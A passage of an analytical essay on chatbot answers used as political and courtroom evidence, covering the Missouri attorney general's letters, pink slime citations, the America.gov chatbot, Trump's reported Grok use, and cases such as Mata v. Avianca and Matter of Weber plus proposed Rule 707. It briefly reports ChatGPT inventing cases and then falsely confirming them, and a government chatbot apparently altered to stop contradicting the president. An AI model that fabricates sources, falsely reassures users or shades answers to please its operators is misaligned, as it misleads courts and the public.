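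The courts have not forced any disclosure of the formula's origin. According to Wikipedia's *Liberation Day tariffs*, the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that Trump's use of emergency powers to impose the tariffs was unlawful. That case was about his legal authority, so the formula's origin did not matter.

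## Politicians and critics who quote chatbots

Officials also quote chatbots, and they have more power to act on the answers than the people who shared the tariff screenshots. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, cited chatbots' rankings of presidents as grounds for demanding internal documents from four technology companies.

### The Missouri letters

The ranking came from a test by MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and technology. On 23 June 2025, its researchers gave six chatbots the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." The table shows the results alongside Bailey's choice of companies.

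| Chatbot | Trump's place among the five | Letter from Bailey |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Last | Yes, to OpenAI |
| Gemini | Last | Yes, to Google |
| Meta AI | Last | Yes, to Meta |
| Copilot | Declined to rank | Yes, to Microsoft |
| Grok | First | No |
| DeepSeek | First | No |

In his 9 July letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump last and that one had refused to answer. But according to the only account he cited, Copilot was the one that refused, so he was asking Microsoft to explain a ranking Copilot never gave. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, correctly names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last, but it still lists Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers".

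Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids false advertising and other deceptive selling. He argued that the companies present their chatbots to Missourians as tools that collect facts and report them without bias. In his view, the ranking did not reflect the plain facts that Trump moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members. By his reasoning, a product that does not reflect such facts is not what its buyers were promised, so the state may investigate it like any other misdescribed product. Bailey also suggested that a company could lose its "safe harbor" over biased answers. This is the protection that federal law, in Section 230, gives websites against liability for what their users post.

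He demanded that each company tell him whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that the algorithms did so in practice. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or demoting any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", and all records of why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that the demand about suppressed inputs could cover virtually all the paperwork of training a language model.

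Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" and told Microsoft to contact his office if it needed more than 30 days. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies* gives the deadline as 23 July, only two weeks away.

### Whether a ranking can be false

Brown (2025) replied in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that the question of who is the "best president" on any subject has no objective answer, because it depends on a person's values. The chatbots' reasons support Brown. When JTA, a Jewish news agency, put the question to ChatGPT, the answer cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" against bankers, and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. The embassy move and the events ChatGPT cited all happened. Bailey's argument and ChatGPT's answer differed on whether a president's record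 on antisemitism consists mainly of his policy towards Israel or of how he treats Jews and antisemites at home, and the prompt didn't specify which.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave opposite accounts of Trump's remarks about the 2017 white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville. ChatGPT counted them against him, while DeepSeek credited him with a hard line against far-right extremism.

Some of the reasoning was poor. Meta AI put Joe Biden first while admitting that its search results contained no direct information on his stance. It put Trump last partly for "overreach", because he had threatened Harvard University over allegations of antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America fairly objected that overreach is a criticism of how Trump uses power and has nothing to do with tolerating antisemitism. The group's own evidence against Biden was also weak. It cited the Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic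 incidents, which rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, but that count doesn't show what Biden did about them.

Bailey's argument doesn't require the ranking to be false, because a company that promised neutrality and then sold opinions could mislead its customers even if each opinion were defensible. But Bailey needed to point to such a promise, and his letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement. The claim that chatbots deliver truth "free from distortion or bias" is in his own words. If neutrality is the standard, putting Trump first breaches it as much as putting him last. Bailey did not write to DeepSeek or to xAI, which makes Grok.

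The companies also had a constitutional defence. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general cannot use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how a company's product ranks a president. The precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association after a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Bailey had made much the same argument in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where his state accused the Biden administration of pressing social networks to remove posts. Missouri lost because the plaintiffs could not show that they had been harmed.

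His point about Section 230 was even weaker. Brown notes that the law protects companies that host other people's content, whether or not they are neutral. If a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own content, advertising it as neutral doesn't affect that protection.

No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, and Bailey has since left office. FIRE believes the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but gives no example of a revised answer. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters, since the documents they turn up can embarrass a company.

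Officials have a much better case when the disputed answer can be checked. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 the top election officials of five states complained to Elon Musk that Grok had given false ballot deadlines after Biden left the presidential race. State law sets ballot deadlines, so a single wrong answer was enough to show a fault. The officials asked X to send users with election questions to a voting information site, and X began directing them to Vote.gov.

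### Rankings and citations as evidence of bias

MRC Free Speech America reported one answer per chatbot to one question, which is too little to show a tendency. It came closer in July 2025, when it asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether each of a series of leaders was good at the job. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* lists presidents of both parties among those leaders, from Abraham Lincoln to Barack Obama. Even when the question is the same, a difference between the answers about Trump and Obama could come from bias or from a difference between the two presidencies, and a one-word answer gives no reasons that might help a reader decide which.

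The group also publicised a study by the American Enterprise Institute, whose economists had criticised the tariff formula. MRC Free Speech America reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek rated 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria, including objectivity and moral integrity, and consistently rated left-of-centre institutions higher. A pattern across many ratings is far better evidence than one ranking of presidents, and this one held even for Grok and DeepSeek, which had put Trump first. But there is no agreed measure of a think tank's objectivity to compare the ratings with. The chatbots may be biased, or they may be repeating reputations found in their training data, deserved or not. Researchers could separate bias from quality by giving chatbots the same policy paper under different think tanks' names and comparing the scores.

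In June 2025 Dan Schneider, vice president of MRC Free Speech America, praised Musk for "greater clarity than his competitors". By October the group was criticising Grok too. After Trump helped to broker a deal between Israel and Hamas, the group asked five chatbots whether left-leaning media should stop calling him antisemitic or fascist, and accused Grok, Gemini and Copilot of joining in the "smears". It seems to have judged the chatbots by whether their conclusions matched its own. A peace deal is also weak evidence on whether someone is a fascist, so a chatbot could reasonably give the same answer after one.

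In India in March 2025, X users asked Grok whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest. Grok favoured Gandhi, and Modi's opponents shared the answer widely as evidence about the two men. But honesty has no agreed scale, and Grok had no private knowledge of either man, so its answer shows at most how the text it learned from and searched tends to describe them.

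Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from a test by two NewsGuard analysts, published in Politico Magazine in September 2026. The analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues recently covered by "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. They used six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. The chatbots cited a pink slime site in 48.2% of 168 responses, and only one response mentioned that such a source was partisan. ChatGPT had the highest rate, 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, 29.2%.

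The analysts chose subjects that they knew these sites had covered, so the 48.2% is not the rate for political questions in general. It still shows how a campaign's message can look like independent confirmation when a chatbot repeats it. A candidate's supporter might quote a chatbot against an opponent without realising that its source was a site on the candidate's own side. In 7.7% of responses, pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text of the answer, and readers would have had to open the source list at the end to find any others.

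The chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites in 36.3% of responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this is probably because the left-leaning sites publish far more often, though a Republican could present the gap as proof of bias. A test for bias would need to compare citations per article published, or use only questions about subjects that both kinds of site had covered equally.

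### The federal government's own chatbot

Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot for finding federal information and services, on 29 September 2026 and called it "damn good". Reporters immediately asked it about his claims. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes answers that widespread fraud had not changed the 2020 election result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale collected more answers. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), the chatbot's answers included that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that it had found no official data for Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

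Democrats quickly used the answers. Senator Adam Schiff of California posted a screenshot in which the chatbot named Biden as the winner in 2020, and commented, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". Reporters at several outlets got the same answer that day, so cherry-picking isn't a concern here. The answer was correct, but it added nothing to the evidence that Biden won, which rests on certified results, recounts and audits. Schiff was using it to show that Trump's own government contradicted him.

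The chatbot then began to refuse some of the same questions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it refused to answer the Associated Press's questions about the election and about his impeachments and felony convictions. On 30 September Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it no longer debunked Trump. Raw Story's headline left out "appears". The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), Fortune's version of the Associated Press report, says that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the article describes the change in the answers without identifying who caused it.

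The chatbot's refusals were less consistent than the headlines suggest. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 a.m. on 30 September, as did an editor in New Jersey, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. In Florida, the chatbot responded differently when asked who won than when asked what federal sources say about who won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from launch day. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, though Dale got a refusal on a similar question that day.

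David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. Whether the model treats a borderline question as political may be a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok, the two models that power the site, may handle such questions differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said that the guardrails might also favour what the president wants.

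The refusals appeared so suddenly, on so many subjects and in such similar words, that chance alone seems an unlikely explanation. A change to the system prompt would explain them better, with stored answers accounting for some of the differences between users. It would still be unclear who ordered the change and why. An official may have wanted to protect the president, or a cautious engineer may have wanted to keep a benefits website out of politics. Dated copies of each version of the system prompt would help settle these questions, but the government has published none, and the chatbot declined to reveal its instructions to Axios.

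Like Bailey, those who accused the administration of censorship drew conclusions from chatbot answers without having seen the chatbots' instructions. Bailey inferred from a low ranking that companies might be coaching their chatbots against Trump, while the administration's critics inferred from refusals that officials had silenced a chatbot to protect him. The critics had stronger evidence, since the answers changed within a day and the White House controlled the site.

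### Whether an answer counts for more from the speaker's own side

People rightly give extra weight to someone who admits a fact that hurts their own cause. In an invented example, a loyal spokesman concedes a point against the president 10% of the time when the point is true and 0.5% of the time when it is false. A concession from him is rare, but it multiplies the odds that the point is true by 20 (0.10/0.005). An honestly reported "true" from the invented chatbot in the first section multiplied the odds by only about 2.7.

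A spokesman's concession is valuable evidence because he wants to avoid making it. Government ownership doesn't by itself make a chatbot avoid concessions. The America.gov chatbot would do so only if its instructions led it to, and its launch-day answers suggest that they did little to discourage concessions. Its answer that Biden won was therefore about as good evidence as the same answer from Gemini or Grok given the same documents. An answer unfavourable to Trump would be stronger evidence if the chatbot still gave it after officials had tried to remove such answers.

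The sources a chatbot cites can still count as an admission. The chatbot's reply on inflation cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an agency now under Trump, and his supporters will find an official figure that contradicts him harder to dismiss than a newspaper's. But federal websites also include pages from earlier administrations. If the chatbot took its statement about warming from a page written under Biden or Obama, the "admission" came from Trump's opponents. Anyone who quotes the chatbot as Trump's own side should therefore check the date of its source.

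Answers from Truth Search AI, the search tool on Trump's social network, Truth Social, had already contradicted him on core policies within days of the tool's launch in August 2025, according to The Independent's *Trump's new AI chatbot keeps fact-checking him*. In a Washington Post article republished by Newstalk ZB, the political communication scholar David Karpf said that officials can assert that yesterday's truth no longer holds, but cannot change what people said in previous years. Trump Media, the network's owner, responded by attacking the reporters.

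People may find a chatbot's answer more persuasive because their own side runs the chatbot, even though the strength of the evidence depends on how the answer was produced. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less convincing when people were warned that it favoured the other party. A Trump supporter cannot easily raise that objection to a chatbot that Trump launched and praised. The same would be true of Democrats and a chatbot run by a Democratic administration.

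### What Trump reportedly asked Grok

On 1 October 2026 Time reported that Trump had consulted a chatbot about a military matter. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. In December 2025 Musk came to the Oval Office for an unannounced meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were carrying drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall.

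American forces seized Maduro the next month, and Venezuelans celebrated in the streets. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. The chatbot's answer was a private forecast, and its apparent success impressed him. But most observers of Venezuela could have predicted that many people would celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler, so the forecast did not test whether Grok could foresee anything harder, such as who would govern the country afterwards.

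Time's account of the conversation relies on unnamed officials and only paraphrases the question and the reply. The capture certainly happened, but nobody has shown that Grok's answer affected the decision. The sequence of events fits several possibilities. The answer may have influenced Trump, he may have already made up his mind and wanted encouragement, which language models tend to give, or he may have given the answer no more weight than a remark from a visitor.

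Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the report in a letter to the White House dated 28 October. They argued that the questions Trump and his aides asked chatbots, and the answers, are presidential records that federal law requires the White House to keep. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the president's use of AI, the protection of classified information and outside companies' access to the conversations. Their request also covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

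Raskin and Garcia's request is stronger than their rhetoric. They called Grok "Hitler-friendly", an allusion to antisemitic statements it had generated, but those statements don't show whether it influenced a decision about Venezuela. They also raised the possibility that faulty chatbot advice had led the military to strike an Iranian school, killing more than 100 children. They worded this as a conditional, but readers may remember only the accusation. The reports they cited don't establish that Grok played a part in the strike.

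As with the tariff formula, a saved conversation would fill some gaps in Time's account by showing when Trump asked, how he worded the question, and whether he asked again after an answer he disliked. It couldn't show why he ordered the operation. If the conversation took place on Musk's account or device, the only full copy might belong to xAI rather than the White House.

Politico quoted a White House official saying that the administration preserves all records required by law. That assurance depends on which laws the administration recognises. The main law on the subject is the Presidential Records Act, passed after Watergate, and in April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it is unconstitutional. Raskin, Garcia and others have filed a brief supporting historians who are suing to enforce the act, according to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force. A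 White House spokeswoman told Good Morning America that under the new retention policy "important records will be preserved". Officials would presumably decide which records are important, so the policy could leave out a president's questions to Grok.

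## Chatbot answers offered to courts

Raskin and Garcia want the White House's chatbot conversations because the logs might reveal something about the people who typed the questions. Prosecutors use chat logs in the same way, since a log can show what a user knew or planned even if every reply in it is wrong. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a man facing fraud charges could not withhold from prosecutors his exchanges with Claude about his defence.

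Invented case citations have caused courts more trouble than chatbot answers offered as evidence. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents decisions that the lawyer then cites in a brief. Judges punish this as misconduct, but it isn't really a problem of evidence, because precedents are law and a judge can look them up.

Like people on X, a few litigants have offered a chatbot's answer as proof, for example that a lawyer's hourly rate is normal or that a bad investment cost a certain sum.

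Something similar happened in the best-known case of invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Eckert Seamans' *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* notes that the false decisions had plausible captions and quotations. After nobody else could find them, Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, gave the court screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz submitted the screenshots to show that ChatGPT had misled him. They were decent evidence of that, but not of the case's existence, because a model that has invented a case will often also confirm that it is real. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

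### Admissibility and weight

A court decides whether to consider a piece of evidence at all (admissibility) and, if so, how much it counts (weight). In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both, and can admit a doubtful document and then give it no weight.

The weight of a chatbot answer as evidence corresponds roughly to its likelihood ratio in the arithmetic of selective showing. Relevance, the most basic test of admissibility, is much easier to meet, because evidence only has to make a fact that matters slightly more or less probable. An answer picked from ten tries, with a likelihood ratio of 1.03, would technically be relevant. Courts therefore have to rely mostly on rules about reliability and authenticity to keep bad chatbot answers away from juries.

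In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a parent had won two administrative hearings about a child's schooling, and federal law lets winning parents recover reasonable lawyers' fees. The Cuddy Law Firm asked for $113,484 plus interest and cited ChatGPT-4 as a "cross-check" on its hourly rates. Judge Engelmayer dismissed the ChatGPT argument in a few sentences. According to ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'*, he awarded $53,050 and said the proper comparison was what clients pay comparable lawyers.

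ChatGPT was probably not the reason the judge halved the firm's bill, although Fortune (2024) made it sound that way. In the opinion, as *Court Dismisses ChatGPT-4's Role in Determining Attorney Billing Rates* reproduces it, the judge acknowledges that the firm relied mainly on other sources, which he also found "problematic". ChatGPT's answers did not make up for the weakness of the rest of the application.

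The firm had not explained what it typed into ChatGPT or what data the answer drew on, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out. A cross-check is useful only if it could have contradicted the firm's rate. Asking what an experienced New York specialist charges might have produced some evidence of the market rate, but asking whether $550 an hour was reasonable would have invited a yes. Legal Dive reports that Engelmayer advised the firm to leave ChatGPT out of future applications "barring a paradigm shift in the reliability of this tool". Chatbots have improved greatly since, and a current one with web search might well find real fee awards, which the firm could cite directly.

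A British tribunal took a similar view in *Oakley v Information Commissioner* (2024), a freedom of information appeal. It gave little weight to a ChatGPT answer because it had no evidence about ChatGPT's sources or method, and it noted that a human expert would have had to explain both. Such tribunals can hear evidence that an ordinary civil court would exclude, so the answer's weakness affected its weight rather than its admissibility.

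### The $250,000 question in *Matter of Weber*

Schopf (2024), in *Matter of Weber*, went further and addressed admissibility. He was the judge of the Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and trusts, in Saratoga County, New York. Owen Weber's aunt Susan managed a trust for him and sold its house on Cat Island in the Bahamas in 2022. He complained that she should have sold it long before. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by supposing she had sold it in 2004 and invested $250,000 in a Vanguard fund.

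Ranson had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculations. At the hearing he could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reaches an answer. He insisted that using such tools for expert reports was generally accepted in his field, but could not name a publication that supported this.

Schopf then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would be worth on 31 January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. These answers did not settle whether Ranson's figure was right. The first differed from it, but Ranson might have typed a different question.

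The three answers lie within about $2,800 of one another, or 0.3%. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that any variation at all "calls into question the reliability and accuracy" of Copilot as a source of evidence. Some of the variation may have come from sampling, or from Copilot finding different web pages. The question was also open to interpretation because it didn't mention fees or reinvested dividends. At most one of the figures can be exactly right, but a 0.3% error would hardly matter in a dispute about whether the aunt owed anything. Three identical answers could also have been wrong. A better test was to calculate the sum from the fund's published returns and compare it with Copilot's answers.

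Schopf also asked Copilot "are you reliable", and it answered "You bet" and suggested a second opinion. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it recommended that experts verify them. He took these answers as a sign that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision. That inference is fair, since the developers presumably trained Copilot to give such warnings. But the warnings are little evidence of whether the calculation was right, because Copilot would probably have added them to a perfect one. In *Mata*, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT a similar question and received false reassurance.

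Ranson's bigger mistakes had nothing to do with Copilot. He calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust received the house in 2008. He seems to have ignored taxes and fund fees, and he left the $485,000 from the actual sale out of his damages report. He also admitted that the standard method in his industry meant going through about 216 investment statements, which he had not done because of the cost. The damages figure would have been wrong even if Copilot had done the multiplication perfectly. People often make the same error when they check an argument with a chatbot, asking it to confirm a step without checking the premises.

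Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures and found no breach of duty, so he could have decided the case without ruling on AI. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing on it. New York courts use these hearings, named after a 1923 case, to decide whether a scientific method is generally accepted in its field. He contrasted Copilot with DNA-analysis software that New York's highest court had accepted in 2022, for which experts had explained the formulas at a full hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles.

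In *Weber*, Schopf distinguished material generated by AI from material a person prepares with AI's help. Ranson used Copilot to check a report he had prepared, which seems to be the second kind, so it is unclear whether the decision's duty to disclose would have covered him. *Weber* is a trial-level decision, so it doesn't bind other New York courts.

Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the case needed no special rule. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot instead should hand over the queries. This seems right for experts like Ranson. A separate duty to disclose would matter more when a lawyer submits a document that doesn't look like the work of a chatbot, because the other side won't know to ask for the prompt.

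### Later cases

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York allowed an expert who had checked his opinion with ChatGPT to testify. The case concerned a splitting maul, a heavy tool for chopping wood, whose head had come off. After finishing his report, the expert asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle, and the answer matched his opinion. The judge saw little risk that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment, since the opinion rested on decades of experience. The opinion can't have come from the chatbot, because he had already written it. But the answer added little support, since it may have matched because he was right or because his description of the problem suggested his solution.

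Judges have also consulted chatbots on their own initiative. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the majority of a Washington, DC, appeals court overturned an animal cruelty conviction over a dog left in a parked car on a very hot day, citing a lack of proof that the dog had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that the danger was common knowledge, and cited ChatGPT's unequivocal answer that the situation he described was harmful. The majority refused to treat ChatGPT as a stand-in for common knowledge.

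Deahl had some reason to use ChatGPT, because the question was what most people know and a language model learns from what a great many people have written. But the model also learns from veterinary textbooks and will correctly answer questions that would stump nearly everyone, so a correct answer from it doesn't show that the fact is common knowledge. Deahl could have asked ChatGPT how many people know that hot cars endanger dogs, though a survey would be better evidence.

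In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what it means to "physically restrain" somebody. The wording of the answers varied a little, but he concluded in a separate opinion that this was no reason for alarm, since ordinary people would also vary in how they explained the phrase. Schopf drew the opposite conclusion from variation in *Weber*, and both judges may be right. Varied answers may reflect the range of ways people ordinarily use a word, but a sum invested in a particular fund on a particular date has only one correct value.

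### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Federal courts already have a reliability test for experts. As Uslaner (2026) summarises it, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts give opinions only if four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the court
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
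- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case

Rule 702 covers AI when an expert relies on it, so it would have applied to Ranson in a federal court. It doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. If Owen Weber had hired no expert, typed the $250,000 question into Copilot himself and offered the printout to a jury, he could have testified that he typed the question and received the answer, but nobody in the courtroom could have explained how Copilot reached it.

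Other rules don't close this gap, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules. Hearsay rules exclude many statements made outside court because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The committee thinks these rules probably don't apply to AI, which nobody could cross-examine anyway. Rule 902(13) lets a party certify that a computer record is authentic, but an authentic printout can still contain a wrong answer. Rule 901(b)(9) mentions accuracy as one way to authenticate the output of a process. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that the committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, thinks the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The standard of proof is also lower for authenticity than for reliability.

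The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended in May 2025 that the judiciary publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same evidence if a witness gave it. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The judiciary published the proposal in August, and comments closed on 16 February 2026.

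The committee revised the text after reading them. The table sets out the main changes.

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
| What it exempts | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
| Expert to show reliability | Not explicitly required | Ordinarily required, with exceptions |
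| Warning the other side | Only discussed in the explanatory note | Required |

Distances from Google Maps are an example of the revised exemption, since courts already accept them without proof.

### How a chatbot answer would fare

According to the note accompanying the revised draft, judges should usually consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit its output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the other side knows enough about how it works.

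A consumer chatbot would do badly on most of these. Many independent groups test chatbots, but seldom on the kind of question a particular lawsuit raises. Ranson couldn't produce his prompt, and Schopf couldn't exactly reproduce even his own result. A saved conversation would solve the first problem but not the second. The note also says that a court should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, unless the party can show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. That is hard to show for a chatbot because its error rate depends so heavily on the topic and the wording. A company could perhaps validate a model for one narrow task, such as calculating investment returns, and a party could then rely on those tests for that task alone.

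Even after a judge admits AI evidence, the note suggests telling jurors not to assume that it is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". This warning addresses the machine heuristic, though experiments on that heuristic suggest that jurors may need the warning less than the committee fears. The note also acknowledges that the absence of cross-examination, the usual remedy for a persuasive but mistaken expert, is a concern.

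Rule 707 covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would not apply to Grok's reply that a politician did or didn't make a certain remark, for example, because that is an ordinary factual claim. A lawyer could still object that the reply only repeats what people had written online, which may well be hearsay, or that it would mislead the jury more than help it. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on those objections.

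The revised definition of AI may also cause trouble. It comes from a statute Congress passed in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A lawyer might argue that a chatbot summarising a document does none of these. Most judges would presumably reject the argument, but the committee could avoid it by mentioning generated text in the definition.

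### Objections to the rule

The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put the total at more than 70 in the agenda for its May meeting, presumably because it counted late comments. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that witnesses at a January hearing were also sceptical.

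Many objected to the term "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a comment from the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, pointed out that "taken literally, a computer printout is 'machine-generated evidence.'" The committee accepted this criticism and switched to "artificial intelligence" to exclude things like emails and faxes.

A more serious worry was that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to do without experts. A chatbot costs far less than Ranson, whose hourly rate was $770. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right about current law, and a test that excludes some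 evidence can't by itself make more of it admissible. But a rule that describes how to offer AI output without an expert might give the idea to lawyers who had never thought of it. The revised draft reduces this risk by ordinarily requiring an expert to show that the system is reliable.

The committee considered stricter and looser versions of that requirement. One would always have required an expert to establish reliability. Another would also have required an expert to testify at trial, so Rule 707 would have added almost nothing to Rule 702. Members preferred the version with exceptions, partly because validation studies might one day show that a system is reliable without anyone vouching for it.

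Some critics wanted tests written for machines. In a statement that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published before its January hearing, one witness complained that readers would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". The reporter answered that separate tests would cause confusion, because a court would judge the same AI output by one standard when an expert presented it and by another when no expert did. The revised draft keeps the same four requirements but spells them out in the rule itself.

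The Department of Justice thinks the rule is unnecessary. Its representative told the committee in May that the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without an expert had yet to arise in court, and that judges could already deal with it under their general power to control how parties present evidence. A federal public defender from Idaho disagreed, saying that defenders already see such evidence. She explained that software for copying a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool that infers from those contents who is connected to whom is different. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists today, especially in criminal cases. But the main association of American criminal defence lawyers urged the committee to pause before adopting the draft rule (NACDL, 2026).

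The known chatbot cases support the department's position. *Weber* and *Ferlito* both involved experts, whom existing rules cover. In *J.G.* a judge sitting without a jury immediately recognised that the answer was unreliable, and in *Ross* it was the judge who asked the chatbot. The defenders' examples come from investigative software, where the accused may never learn how the program reached its conclusion. Published rulings probably understate that problem, since an answer that nobody challenges rarely appears in case law.

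### Proving that the chatbot wrote it

A chatbot's answer has to be genuine before its reliability matters, so a party who offers a screenshot of one first has to authenticate it under Rule 901, by giving the jury enough evidence to find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and the person who took the screenshot could normally meet it by testifying, "I typed this and got that", although a copy from the chatbot's company would be better evidence.

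Judges have been reluctant to let lawyers cast general doubt on screenshots. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a lawyer who wanted to show jurors how to fake a ChatGPT conversation but had no sign that the other side had faked one.

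The committee has drafted a second rule, 901(c), for evidence alleged to have been fabricated by generative AI. The party alleging a fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other party would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a stricter test than usual. Under current law, a party can often answer a credible deepfake allegation by calling a witness who recognises the people in a video. The committee's reporter cited a Virginia case in which such testimony was enough. The reporter also cited a New York appeal in which judges excluded a video as insufficiently authenticated, with a dissent about who should bear the burden of proof.

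The draft covers text as well as video, so it would apply to a chatbot transcript that another chatbot invented, but not to a screenshot that someone altered with ordinary editing software. In May, one committee member asked why a rule should treat AI fakes differently from other forgeries. The chairman answered that AI fakes are easy to make, hard to detect and, as audio or video, very influential with juries. The question is a good one for screenshots of text, because a few lines of ChatGPT dialogue have been easy to fake, with or without AI, since ChatGPT appeared.

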